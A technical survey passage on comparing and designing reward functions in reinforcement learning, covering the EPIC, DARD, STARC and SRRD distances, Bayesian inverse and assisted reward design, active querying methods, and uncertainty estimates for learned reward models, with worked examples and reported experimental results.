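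In the example, the shaped reward for going from standing to walking is 1.8. With all three states equally likely, the shaped reward averages −0.77 for leaving the walking state, 0.23 for leaving the standing state and 0.23 overall. The canonical value is $1.8-0.69-0.23-0.21=0.67$. The original reward averages 1/3 for leaving each state and 1/3 overall, so its canonical value is $1+0.3-0.33-0.3$, which is also 0.67. The two rewards also have the same canonical value on each of the other eight transitions.

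The second stage calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Positive scaling doesn't change correlation, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale. It is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

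Another reward pays 1 for being upright, whether standing or walking. For arriving in the lying, standing and walking states, the walking reward has canonical values $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ and the upright reward has $(-\tfrac23,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. Their correlation and distance are both 0.5. A reward that pays 0.5 for standing and 1 for walking is closer to the walking reward, at a distance of 0.26.

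A robot trained on the upright reward has no reason to walk, but one trained on the half-credit reward should still learn to walk. A distance above zero therefore doesn't mean that the best policies differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) reports that EPIC distances distinguished between rewards whose policies seemed similar, and describes this as a limitation of EPIC.

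The difference may matter later, though. On a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same best route when every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27 because one penalises falling off a cliff. Once the agent can slip, the best route under that reward becomes a detour.

Correlating the returns of whole episodes is simpler than computing EPIC, but shaping affects the result when episodes start in different places. In a task where a point had to reach the centre of a line from random positions, the distance between a sparse reward and its shaped version was 0.56 with this method and less than 0.001 with EPIC.

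### Do close rewards train similar policies?

Gleave and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze. They learned four rewards from data and designed a fifth, called Mirage, to make the distances misleading. Mirage equals the true reward almost everywhere but is higher near a false goal than at the real one. They measured each reward's distance from the true one using recordings of random actions, an expert policy, and a mixture of both. Then they trained policies with nine seeds per reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

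| Reward | Distance, random recordings | Distance, expert recordings | Distance, mixed recordings | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
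| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separated the two learned rewards that worked from the two that failed. It couldn't reliably rank the two that worked, since the more distant one did better in the changed maze. A designer could use such a distance to discard bad candidates but not to pick the best of several good ones.

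Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found a case where EPIC gets even the coarse order of two rewards wrong. The task was to move a robot arm to a target. A reward learned from preferences had an EPIC distance of 0.165 from the true reward, and the policy trained on it had a return of 33. A reward learned from reward labels was slightly farther from the true reward, at 0.182, but the policy trained on it had a return of 82.

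They attribute this to EPIC pairing states at random when it calculates the canonical form, which means it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as an arm jumping from one pose to another. A learned reward is never trained on such transitions, so its output there is close to arbitrary. To check this, they built a reward that matched a shaped version of the true one on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. Training with this reward produced an excellent policy, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.53.

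A reward written as code always gives a definite value, but that value can be just as unhelpful. For example, a penalty on the squared change in joint angles is tiny in normal movement but would be enormous for a jump between random poses, so it could dominate the comparison.

Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, which draws next states from a model of the environment's physics. DARD gave the noisy reward a distance of 0 and ordered the two learned rewards correctly, but their distances were close, at 0.050 and 0.064, even though one reward succeeded and the other failed. DARD also works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, which Wulfe and colleagues say is common in robotics with short time steps and smooth rewards.

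A larger distance doesn't always lead to a worse policy either. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward function and a policy together in a 10-by-10 grid world. After 400,000 steps, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise, but new policies trained on it did not get noticeably worse.

### What the distance guarantees

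Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If a designer uses the best policy for reward $B$ but judges it by reward $A$, the loss in return is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of reward $A$. The factor $K$ is large if the best policies make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution, and infinite if such a transition is missing altogether.

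The bound is loose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the size of reward $A$ is 0.5. No policy can then lose more than 100. Even with $K=1$, the smallest possible value, the bound is below 100 only when the distance is under 0.125. With $K=10$, the distance must be under 0.0125.

Skalse and colleagues' more basic objection is that the bound compares the loss with the size of the reward rather than with how much the policies' returns can differ. A reward can be large on transitions that no policy can influence.

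Suppose the robot can't go straight from lying down to walking, but two reward functions both give 20 for doing so. For any other step that ends in walking, one gives 1 and the other −1. Every policy that is good under one reward function is bad under the other. Yet their EPIC distance over all nine transitions is only 0.08, because the shared 20 dominates the correlation. The bound still holds, but it grows with the 20, which the robot can never obtain. A robot that starts lying down can never gain or lose more than 9.

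EPIC distance doesn't give a lower bound on regret either. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can have a positive EPIC distance and still rank all policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound for arbitrary environments, because all policies are equally good in an environment where actions have no effect.

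### STARC

STARC (standardised reward comparison) avoids this by measuring distance within one particular environment. It is a family of distances that follow the same recipe: put each reward in a standard form, divide by its size, and measure how far apart the results are. One standard form is

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]-V^{\pi}(s)$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random. The formula gives the amount by which action $a$ is better or worse than what $\pi$ would do on average. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers $V^{\pi}(s)$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so its effect cancels.

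The next state $S'$ comes from the environment's real physics. This excludes impossible transitions, so the two rewards that share the 20 become exact opposites, with the largest possible distance. Averaging over next states also removes differences that don't change any policy's expected return. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other is equivalent to a reward of 1 for both.

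Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For other pairs, the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss under the first reward, measured as a share of the range of possible returns. The worst case covers any change from one policy to another that the second reward rates at least as highly, so the upper bound also applies to partly trained policies. Any other distance that gives both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

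The lower bound guarantees that two rewards separated by a large distance seriously disagree about some pair of policies, but training might never produce either policy. For example, the walking reward and the half-credit reward have a positive STARC distance because they disagree about whether a robot that always stands is better than one that mostly lies down and occasionally walks, though both favour constant walking.

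Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states. The correlation with the regret of the best policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Measuring size and distance differently raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. With EPIC's canonical form, one combination of size and distance measures reduced the correlation to 0.052.

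These results are encouraging, but random rewards differ from one another much more than 16 answers to the same prompt do, and correlations usually fall when the items are more alike. The experiment also calculated the best policies exactly, so it doesn't test whether a training algorithm would find them.

### When most transitions are missing

EPIC's averages assume that rewards are available for transitions between all pairs of states. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 such pairs, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that when only recorded rewards are available, the usual approximation gives the wrong averages because it divides by the full number of pairs even if most are missing. As a result, the shaping no longer cancels.

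They demonstrated this with a constant reward in an environment with eight states, adding random shaping 1,000 times. With complete data, one transition's canonical value was the same every time, as it should be. The value's standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

An alternative, SRRD (sparsity resilient reward distance), takes most of its averages over next states that actually follow in the data, and adds four more averages to cancel the shaping this leaves. If these forward transitions are rarely missing, the upper limit on the remaining shaping error is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

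Nyanhongo and colleagues first measured the distance between two shaped versions of the same reward on 20-by-20 grids. The correct distance is 0, and SRRD approached it with less data than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, EPIC was almost as inaccurate as a plain correlation that does not correct for shaping.

A second test used the distances to identify which agent a reward belonged to by finding the most similar labelled rewards. It covered seven domains, from grid worlds to StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD had a small but consistent advantage. It was the most accurate in 23 of the 28 combinations, and its average accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 70.0% for DARD, 69.9% for EPIC and 67.3% for the plain correlation.

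Sparse data is less of a problem when the candidates are programs written by a language model than when only recorded rewards are available, because a designer who has the code can run it to calculate missing rewards. The code may still behave strangely on impossible transitions.

### How uncertain is the distance itself?

EPIC can be quick to compute, with little sampling error. Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds on the point task, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. At that rate, comparing all 120 pairs among 16 candidates would take about 80 seconds, while one training run on the same task took 16 minutes.

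STARC can be much harder to estimate. Skalse and colleagues tried it on a simulated robot arm, using a scale on which opposite rewards are 2 apart and unrelated ones 1.41. They estimated the distance between a reward and its shaped version as 0.90 when it should be 0, and the distance between a reward and its negative as 1.71 when it should be 2. Independent noise in both rewards would have this effect, because it moves every estimate towards 1.41. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, but a designer looking for duplicates near 0 would have found none.

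More samples don't help if they come from the wrong behaviour. The 95% interval for Mirage's distance was 0.00002 to 0.00009 with expert recordings and 0.38 to 0.41 with mixed recordings. Both intervals are narrow because each only describes the error for its own collection. The expert never went near the false goal, so the expert recordings gave a distance close to zero.

The three-state robot shows how much the coverage distribution matters even when no state is missing. The table gives the EPIC distance from the walking reward:

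| Share of transitions ending in lying, standing, walking | Half credit for standing | Full credit for standing |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 49%, 2%, 49% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The half-credit reward is closer in every row, so the order is stable. But a reward that gives the robot no reason to walk has a distance of 0.14 in the second row, which is smaller than the 0.55 in the third row for a reward that does give it a reason. A fixed threshold is therefore meaningful only if the coverage distribution is also fixed. Almost all reward functions have a distance close to 0.5 under the STARC distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), so a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that two rewards half agree.

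Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions, as their mixed recordings did. A designer choosing between candidates could also calculate the distances on several collections of transitions. Two candidates that are close on all of them are more likely to be real duplicates than two that are close on only one.

### Using distances to choose candidates

None of these experiments used a distance to decide which candidates to train on. Nyanhongo and colleagues mention screening rewards before training as a possible application. Gleave and colleagues suggest clustering learned rewards when no true reward is available, and expect larger clusters to be more likely correct because several methods reached similar results. But if the candidates all come from one language model, a large cluster could also be the same mistake repeated.

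The most direct use would be to group candidates whose distance from each other is nearly zero and train on one from each group. Unlike text comparison, this would not depend on how the code is written. But the distances are designed to ignore shaping, which can determine whether a robot learns anything. If training on one candidate fails, others in its group may still work, so a designer should start with the one that gives the most feedback during the task.

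Distances could also help choose a varied set of candidates. A simple method starts with one candidate and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen. If only four training runs are possible, this avoids using them all on versions of the same idea. However, the method also favors faulty candidates, because one with a reversed sign is as far as possible from the sensible ones. Checking candidates against ranked trajectories first would remove some of the faulty ones.

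If a trusted reference reward is available, a candidate's distance from it estimates the candidate's reliability. This use has the most evidence, mainly from the maze and robot-arm experiments. EPIC also satisfies the triangle inequality, so if a substitute that takes fewer resources is within 0.05 of the reference, a candidate's distances from the two differ by at most 0.05.

For some tasks, the task score can serve as the reference. The walking robot's score, for example, is a sum over time steps, so it is a reward function. A candidate far from the reference is suspect, but the closest candidate may not be the best one to train on. In Ma and colleagues' Eureka experiments, rewards that correlated only weakly with the human-written ones often produced better policies. A copy of a sparse task score would also rank first in closeness, just as it would pass CARD's check.

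## Inverse and assisted reward design: uncertainty about what the designer wants

A candidate reward can match the task score perfectly and still miss something the designer wants. For example, a designer who scores a walking robot on speed may also want it to stay upright, and may realise this only after seeing it lean. ORSO and most of the other methods so far take the score as given. Bayesian methods instead treat the intended reward as unknown and use whatever the designer writes or chooses as evidence about it.

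### A prior, an observation and a posterior

Suppose the designer wants either speed alone or speed with an upright posture. Before seeing any evidence, we give speed alone a probability of 80%. The designer then watches a clip of a fast robot that leans and a clip of a slightly slower robot that stays upright, and prefers the upright one.

| | Speed only | Speed and posture |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
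| Chance of choosing the upright robot | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Product of the two | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Posterior probability | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The last row divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.50. If the designer makes the same choice for a second, similar pair, the probability that posture matters rises to 0.56.

The chances in the second row come from an assumed model of how people choose. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, is

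$$P(\text{A over B})=\frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)}+e^{\beta R(B)}}$$

where $R$ is the reward function under consideration and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option.

The prior also affects the result. If the probability that posture matters started at 50% instead of 20%, a single choice would raise it to 69%. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cautions that the prior must be chosen carefully when a method infers rewards from demonstrations in this way. With infinitely many possible rewards, the sum becomes an integral that is usually impossible to compute, so *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution.

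### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this reasoning to the reward function that the designer wrote. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. If $w^*$ is the intended set of weights and $\tilde w$ the written one, then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),\qquad P(w^*\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

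Here $\tilde\phi$ lists what the robot does in the training environment when it maximises the written reward, such as how many steps it takes on each type of ground. The normalising constant $Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

For example, suppose a robot has to reach a target, and each step adds −1 to the reward. On the training map, it can cross four squares of grass or go around on six squares of dirt. Under the written reward, it goes around. We want to know whether the designer objects to the robot crossing grass. To keep the calculation short, assume the designer could have written only two rewards, one for each route, and that $\beta = 1$.

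If each square of grass carries an extra penalty of 1, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8, so the designer would write the reward for the dirt route with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})=0.88$. If grass carries no extra penalty, the grass route is worth −4, and the probability is only 0.12. With equal priors, seeing the designer write the reward for the dirt route therefore implies an 88% chance that the designer wants the robot to avoid grass.

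The training map has no lava, so every route has a lava count of zero. The intended weight on lava is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and $Z$, so it cannot affect the result. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of 0.

### Why a cautious planner avoids the lava

Now the robot is on a new map, where the shortest route takes six steps and crosses two squares of lava. A detour on dirt takes ten steps. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to three possible lava weights:

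| Route | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −26 | −6 | 14 | −6 | −26 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that optimises the reward exactly as written goes through the lava, and one that maximises the average reward over the posterior does too, because averaging discards the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case over a sample of reward functions from the posterior, which here is the detour.

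The worst case depends on which reference is assigned zero reward. In the table, dirt is the reference and all the uncertainty is about lava. If lava were the reference, the uncertainty would be about dirt instead, so the same planner could prefer lava. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference was the robot's average behaviour in the training environment. Taking the worst case separately at each step also helped, because a small sample of rewards may not contain one that is pessimistic about every type of ground.

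The main experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simpler versions, the robot could identify each type of ground. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava, one indicating grass and the other the target.

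In the harder versions, the robot received only 50 noisy measurements per square and had no label for lava. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a linear function of those measurements. When the reward used a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, all methods did much worse, partly because it sometimes classified lava as the target. The researchers generated all the designer's rewards themselves, so the experiments don't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the model assumes.

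The drawback of caution is that the robot would avoid the unfamiliar squares even if they were full of gold, as in the +10 column. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) discusses similar pessimism in training language models, where the reward is a learned model. Pessimism limits the damage from not knowing the intended reward, but it leaves the robot just as uncertain. Asking the designer about lava would reduce that uncertainty.

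### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of questions for the designer. In its example, a shopper would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. The reward function she writes penalises price and stopovers but not overnight flights. It still picks the right flight in training, so it gives no evidence about how much she minds overnight flights.

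The system then offers her two reward functions that ignore stopovers. One leads to an 8-dollar daytime flight and the other to a 6-dollar overnight flight. She prefers the first, which shows that she would pay at least 2 dollars to avoid flying overnight. Comparing two mediocre options provides information that the best option did not.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flight shopping and a navigation task. After as few as five questions, even small sets of rewards chosen at random led to better decisions in new environments than plain Inverse Reward Design. Choosing the sets for their expected information worked better still. The system calculated a policy for each of 100 rewards in advance, so the questions required no further planning. A designer who has already trained a policy on each of 16 candidates could similarly compare them in many ways without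 another training run.

### Simulating where plausible rewards disagree

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, look for the best environment to show the designer next. The designer writes a reward, the system proposes an environment where it may fail, and the designer revises it. The system treats each revision as new evidence, using the same model as Inverse Reward Design. It chooses the environment $M$ with the highest expected information gain:

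$$f(M)=H[w^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[H[w^*\mid\tilde w,M]\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the current uncertainty about the intended reward, and the second is the average uncertainty that will remain after the designer responds to $M$.

Take four equally plausible rewards for the walking robot, which amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. The table assumes that the designer always recognises the intended behaviour:

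| Test environment | Behaviour under the four rewards | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | All the same | 0 bits |
| Stairs | Three the same, one different | 0.81 bits |
| Slippery floor | Two pairs | 1 bit |
| Rubble | All different | 2 bits |

Simulating the flat floor would leave all four probabilities at 25%, because the designer would respond the same way whichever reward matches their intent. Showing the designer one clip of each behaviour on rubble could be enough to identify the right reward.

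Disagreement is less informative if the designer can't judge it reliably. If the designer picks the wrong pair on the slippery floor 20% of the time, the expected information drops from 1 bit to 0.28 bits.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The reward had six components, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. The environments differed in the starting positions of two other cars and two traffic cones, with about 274,000 combinations for development and 91,000 for the final test. The researchers compared their method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the hardest ones, where the obstacles were closest.

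With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to lower regret than either alternative. Some of these environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward caused a crash. The simulated designers made more errors than the system assumed, but their errors still followed the assumed model, which probably improved the results.

He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own university, who designed rewards over four rounds. Since nobody knew the experts' true preferences, the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. Rewards designed with the proposed environments caused the fewest violations on average. But in several of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would have missed them. In some of these,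 the car narrowly avoided a crash.

The experts could design one reward for all environments so far or a separate reward for only the newest one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) had introduced the second option, which combines the separate rewards into one posterior and is less work for the designer.

### The simulation needed to find a good question

To find where plausible rewards disagree, the system has to work out what each would make the robot do. He and Dragan represented the posterior by 500 sampled rewards and considered 64 environments at a time, so each proposal required solving 32,000 planning problems. With a simple car model, they could plan about 158 trajectories per second in large batches, and a proposal took four minutes. If each planning problem were instead a 16-minute training run, one proposal would take almost a year on a single machine.

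A smaller set of candidates makes this feasible. A designer could train one policy for each of 16 candidates on varied terrain, then run every policy in 64 environments, which would take 16 training runs and 1,024 short simulations. However, a policy may behave oddly on rubble because it has not learned to cross rubble, and the designer could mistake poor training for a bad reward.

The normalising constant adds to the computation, because it requires a policy for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it with a sample of such rewards, or treat the written reward as $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces. The second method compares that behaviour with other possible trajectories, so it doesn't require solving the task for each alternative reward.

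### Asking only what would change the policy

A robot can find the best policy without knowing the whole reward. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food but can take only four steps. It doesn't know how much its owner likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Only two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask only about apples and corn.

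Their method, IDRL, formalises this in two steps. It first samples plausible rewards from the posterior, finds a good policy for each, and picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain. It then chooses the question expected to reduce that uncertainty the most. The cherry's value cancels out of the difference, so asking about it would be useless even if that value were completely unknown.

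In one test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a target. A simulated expert rated short clips of their behaviour. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings:

| How the method chose clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 | 2–3 hours |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2–3 hours |
| IDRL, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 | About 40 hours |
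| IDRL, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 | About 20 and 10 hours |

Choosing clips to learn about the whole reward worked no better than choosing them at random, because many of the clips came from parts of the corridor that didn't matter for the policy. IDRL needed far fewer ratings but much more computation. Its advantage was small on a simple driving task. On standard robot tasks it learned faster on average, but on a few it did worse than choosing questions at random.

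IDRL is designed for a single environment. If someone moves a wall and the pear comes within reach, the robot will have learned nothing about the pear's value. He and Dragan's method would account for the new layout in advance if it was among the development environments. IDRL therefore suits a robot that will work where it was trained. A robot that will meet new terrain also needs to learn about rewards that don't yet affect its behaviour. Neither robot needs to ask more questions if all plausible rewards lead to the same policy wherever it will work.

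### Work from 2025 and 2026

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extends environment design to comparisons between pairs of trajectories. It samples varied rewards from the posterior and finds a trajectory that would be good under each. It then uses Bayesian optimisation to search for an environment in which comparing two of these trajectories would be informative, for example by moving objects on a table or changing the surface of a road.

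In simulation, the correlation between CRED's learned rewards and the true ones reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for moving a cup across a table and 0.906 for a delivery route. Learning was slower or less accurate without environment design. Choosing environments at random was also worse in nearly every comparison, although random trajectories in random environments did well on the delivery task.

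In a study with 25 people, CRED reached a median correlation of 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on the delivery task after six questions per task. The better of the two other methods reached 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Tung and colleagues had told the participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics. The study therefore shows that CRED can recover a known preference from a few answers, but not that it helps people discover one they had overlooked.

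Choosing questions by information gain can also lead to the wrong questions if the posterior is confidently wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee by demonstration and pays attention to the distance from a laptop but not from people. The robot may then infer that distance from people doesn't matter. The paper's method first identifies such neglected features and discards what the demonstrations implied about them. It keeps the evidence about well-taught features and uses a language model to estimate which features are irrelevant.

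In simulation, the method raised the robot's reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 people, the method again did better, and so did telling participants which feature to focus on. But the system had the correct list of neglected features, which a real system would have to estimate. In simulations with one neglected feature, directing attention to it helped at first and then hurt, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

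*BED-LLM* (2025) uses expected information gain to choose which questions a language model asks users about their preferences. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a shopping assistant that chose questions this way was more likely to find the customer's preferred product. Eureka and URDP begin with a batch of reward programs from a language model, but none of these experiments did, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for such programs.

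### When the model of the designer is wrong

All these posteriors depend on assumptions about how people make choices. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors in the model of human choice can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward in specially constructed cases. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

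*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one farther away. A system that assumes they considered both will conclude that the larger reward isn't worth much more to them.

The system also needs accurate information about the options the person had. Suppose a designer picks the best of 16 reward functions written by a language model, none of which mentions posture. If the system assumes the designer could have written any reward function, it may treat the choice as evidence that posture doesn't matter. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some errors of this kind make no difference on average, while others lead to worse behaviour.

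Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, keep a region of reward weights that fit the person's answers, without using probabilities. They ask further questions until the region is small enough. The method doesn't require an estimate of how often people make mistakes, but a mistaken answer could exclude the right weights.

### When the intended reward is missing

A posterior can only divide probability among the rewards under consideration. Suppose the designer wants a quiet robot, but there are only two candidates, the first rewarding speed and the second posture. If each of the designer's answers has a probability of 0.5 under the first candidate and 0.4 under the second, every answer multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 1.25. Starting from equal priors, the first candidate has a 99% probability after 20 answers, even though it predicts the designer's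 choices no better than a coin toss.

If the candidate set lacks something important, asking the designer more questions increases confidence in the wrong reward. A simple safeguard is to check how often the leading candidate correctly predicts the designer's new answers. If it does little better than chance on pairs that the designer finds easy to judge, the set is probably incomplete in this way.

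Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to work unless the prior includes a good approximation of the intended reward. A linear function of a square's colour, for instance, probably can't express which types of ground are dangerous. Mindermann and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the designer choose among simple linear rewards while the system considers more complex ones. In their experiments, these choices were enough to infer a reward with hundreds of interactions between features.

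If the designer notices that a component is missing, He and Dragan's method can add it, but the system must then reinterpret every earlier reward with the new component included. A language model could also suggest missing components, but the system would then depend on which ones the model suggests. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) studied a learner whose hypotheses all came from a language model, and found that asking the most informative question could backfire because the answer eliminated many hypotheses at once and the learner had to get replacements from the same model.

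## Learned reward models that report their own uncertainty

Bayesian reward design needs a set of possible rewards to assign probabilities to. A neural network can instead learn a reward directly from people's choices between pairs of examples. Developers often train chatbots with rewards learned this way because it is hard to write code that scores how helpful an answer is. The method also works for robots. Each trained network is a candidate reward function. It may be accurate on one input and badly wrong on another, so a useful estimate of its reliability must vary by input.

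### From comparisons to a reward

The usual training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with $\beta$ fixed at 1:

$$P(\text{A over B})=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the network scores one clip of a walking robot 1.5 and another 0.5, it predicts a probability of $\sigma(1)=0.73$ that a person will prefer the first. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second.

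A network's prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' rewards, so networks that make the same prediction can still give each clip very different scores. For example, a network that scores the clips 5.5 and 4.5 makes the same prediction as one that scores them 1.5 and 0.5, even though their scores for each clip differ by 4 points. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a small loss that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero.

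### Four ways to get an interval

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods that produce both a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$ for each input. The interval around each reward is $r\pm b\,u$, where $b$ sets its width. If two clips have intervals of $1.5\pm0.4$ and $0.5\pm0.4$, the difference in reward is between 0.2 and 1.8, so the probability that the first clip is preferred is between 0.55 and 0.86. A prediction counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap, as here.

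- **Ensemble of heads.** A pretrained language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Twenty small networks with different random starting values each calculate a reward from it. Their average is $r$, their standard deviation is $u$, and $b$ is 2. An extra loss keeps each network close to its own starting values, so that the networks remain different.
- **Ensemble of adapters.** Eight sets of small adjustments (LoRA adapters) each change all layers of the language model. The average and standard deviation again give $r$ and $u$. The members can differ in how they process the text, but training them takes more computation.
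- **Dropout.** The reward depends on how much more likely an answer has become since the language model was fine-tuned on the comparisons. Switching off random parts of the embedding 20 times gives 20 rewards, and $b$ is 2.
- **Bayesian final layer.** The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and the uncertainty comes from an approximate posterior over the weights, with $b=0.5$.

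The Bayesian method needs only one network. For an answer with embedding $z$,

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top+\lambda I$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers in each training comparison, and $\lambda$ is a small number that comes from the prior. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, for length and politeness. In 100 comparisons the answers differed by 1 in length, and in 4 others they differed by 1 in politeness. Ignoring $\lambda$, one unit of length then has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$ and one unit of politeness $1/\sqrt4=0.5$.

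Swapping $z^+$ and $z^-$ leaves $H$ unchanged, so the uncertainty depends on which answers people compared but not on which they chose. It is the same whether they all preferred the polite answer or were evenly split.

### What RewardUQ found

The researchers started from two families of language models. Qwen3 models are general-purpose and have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons to predict preferences. The researchers trained them further on one of three datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. They tried the adapter and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, because these methods take more computation.

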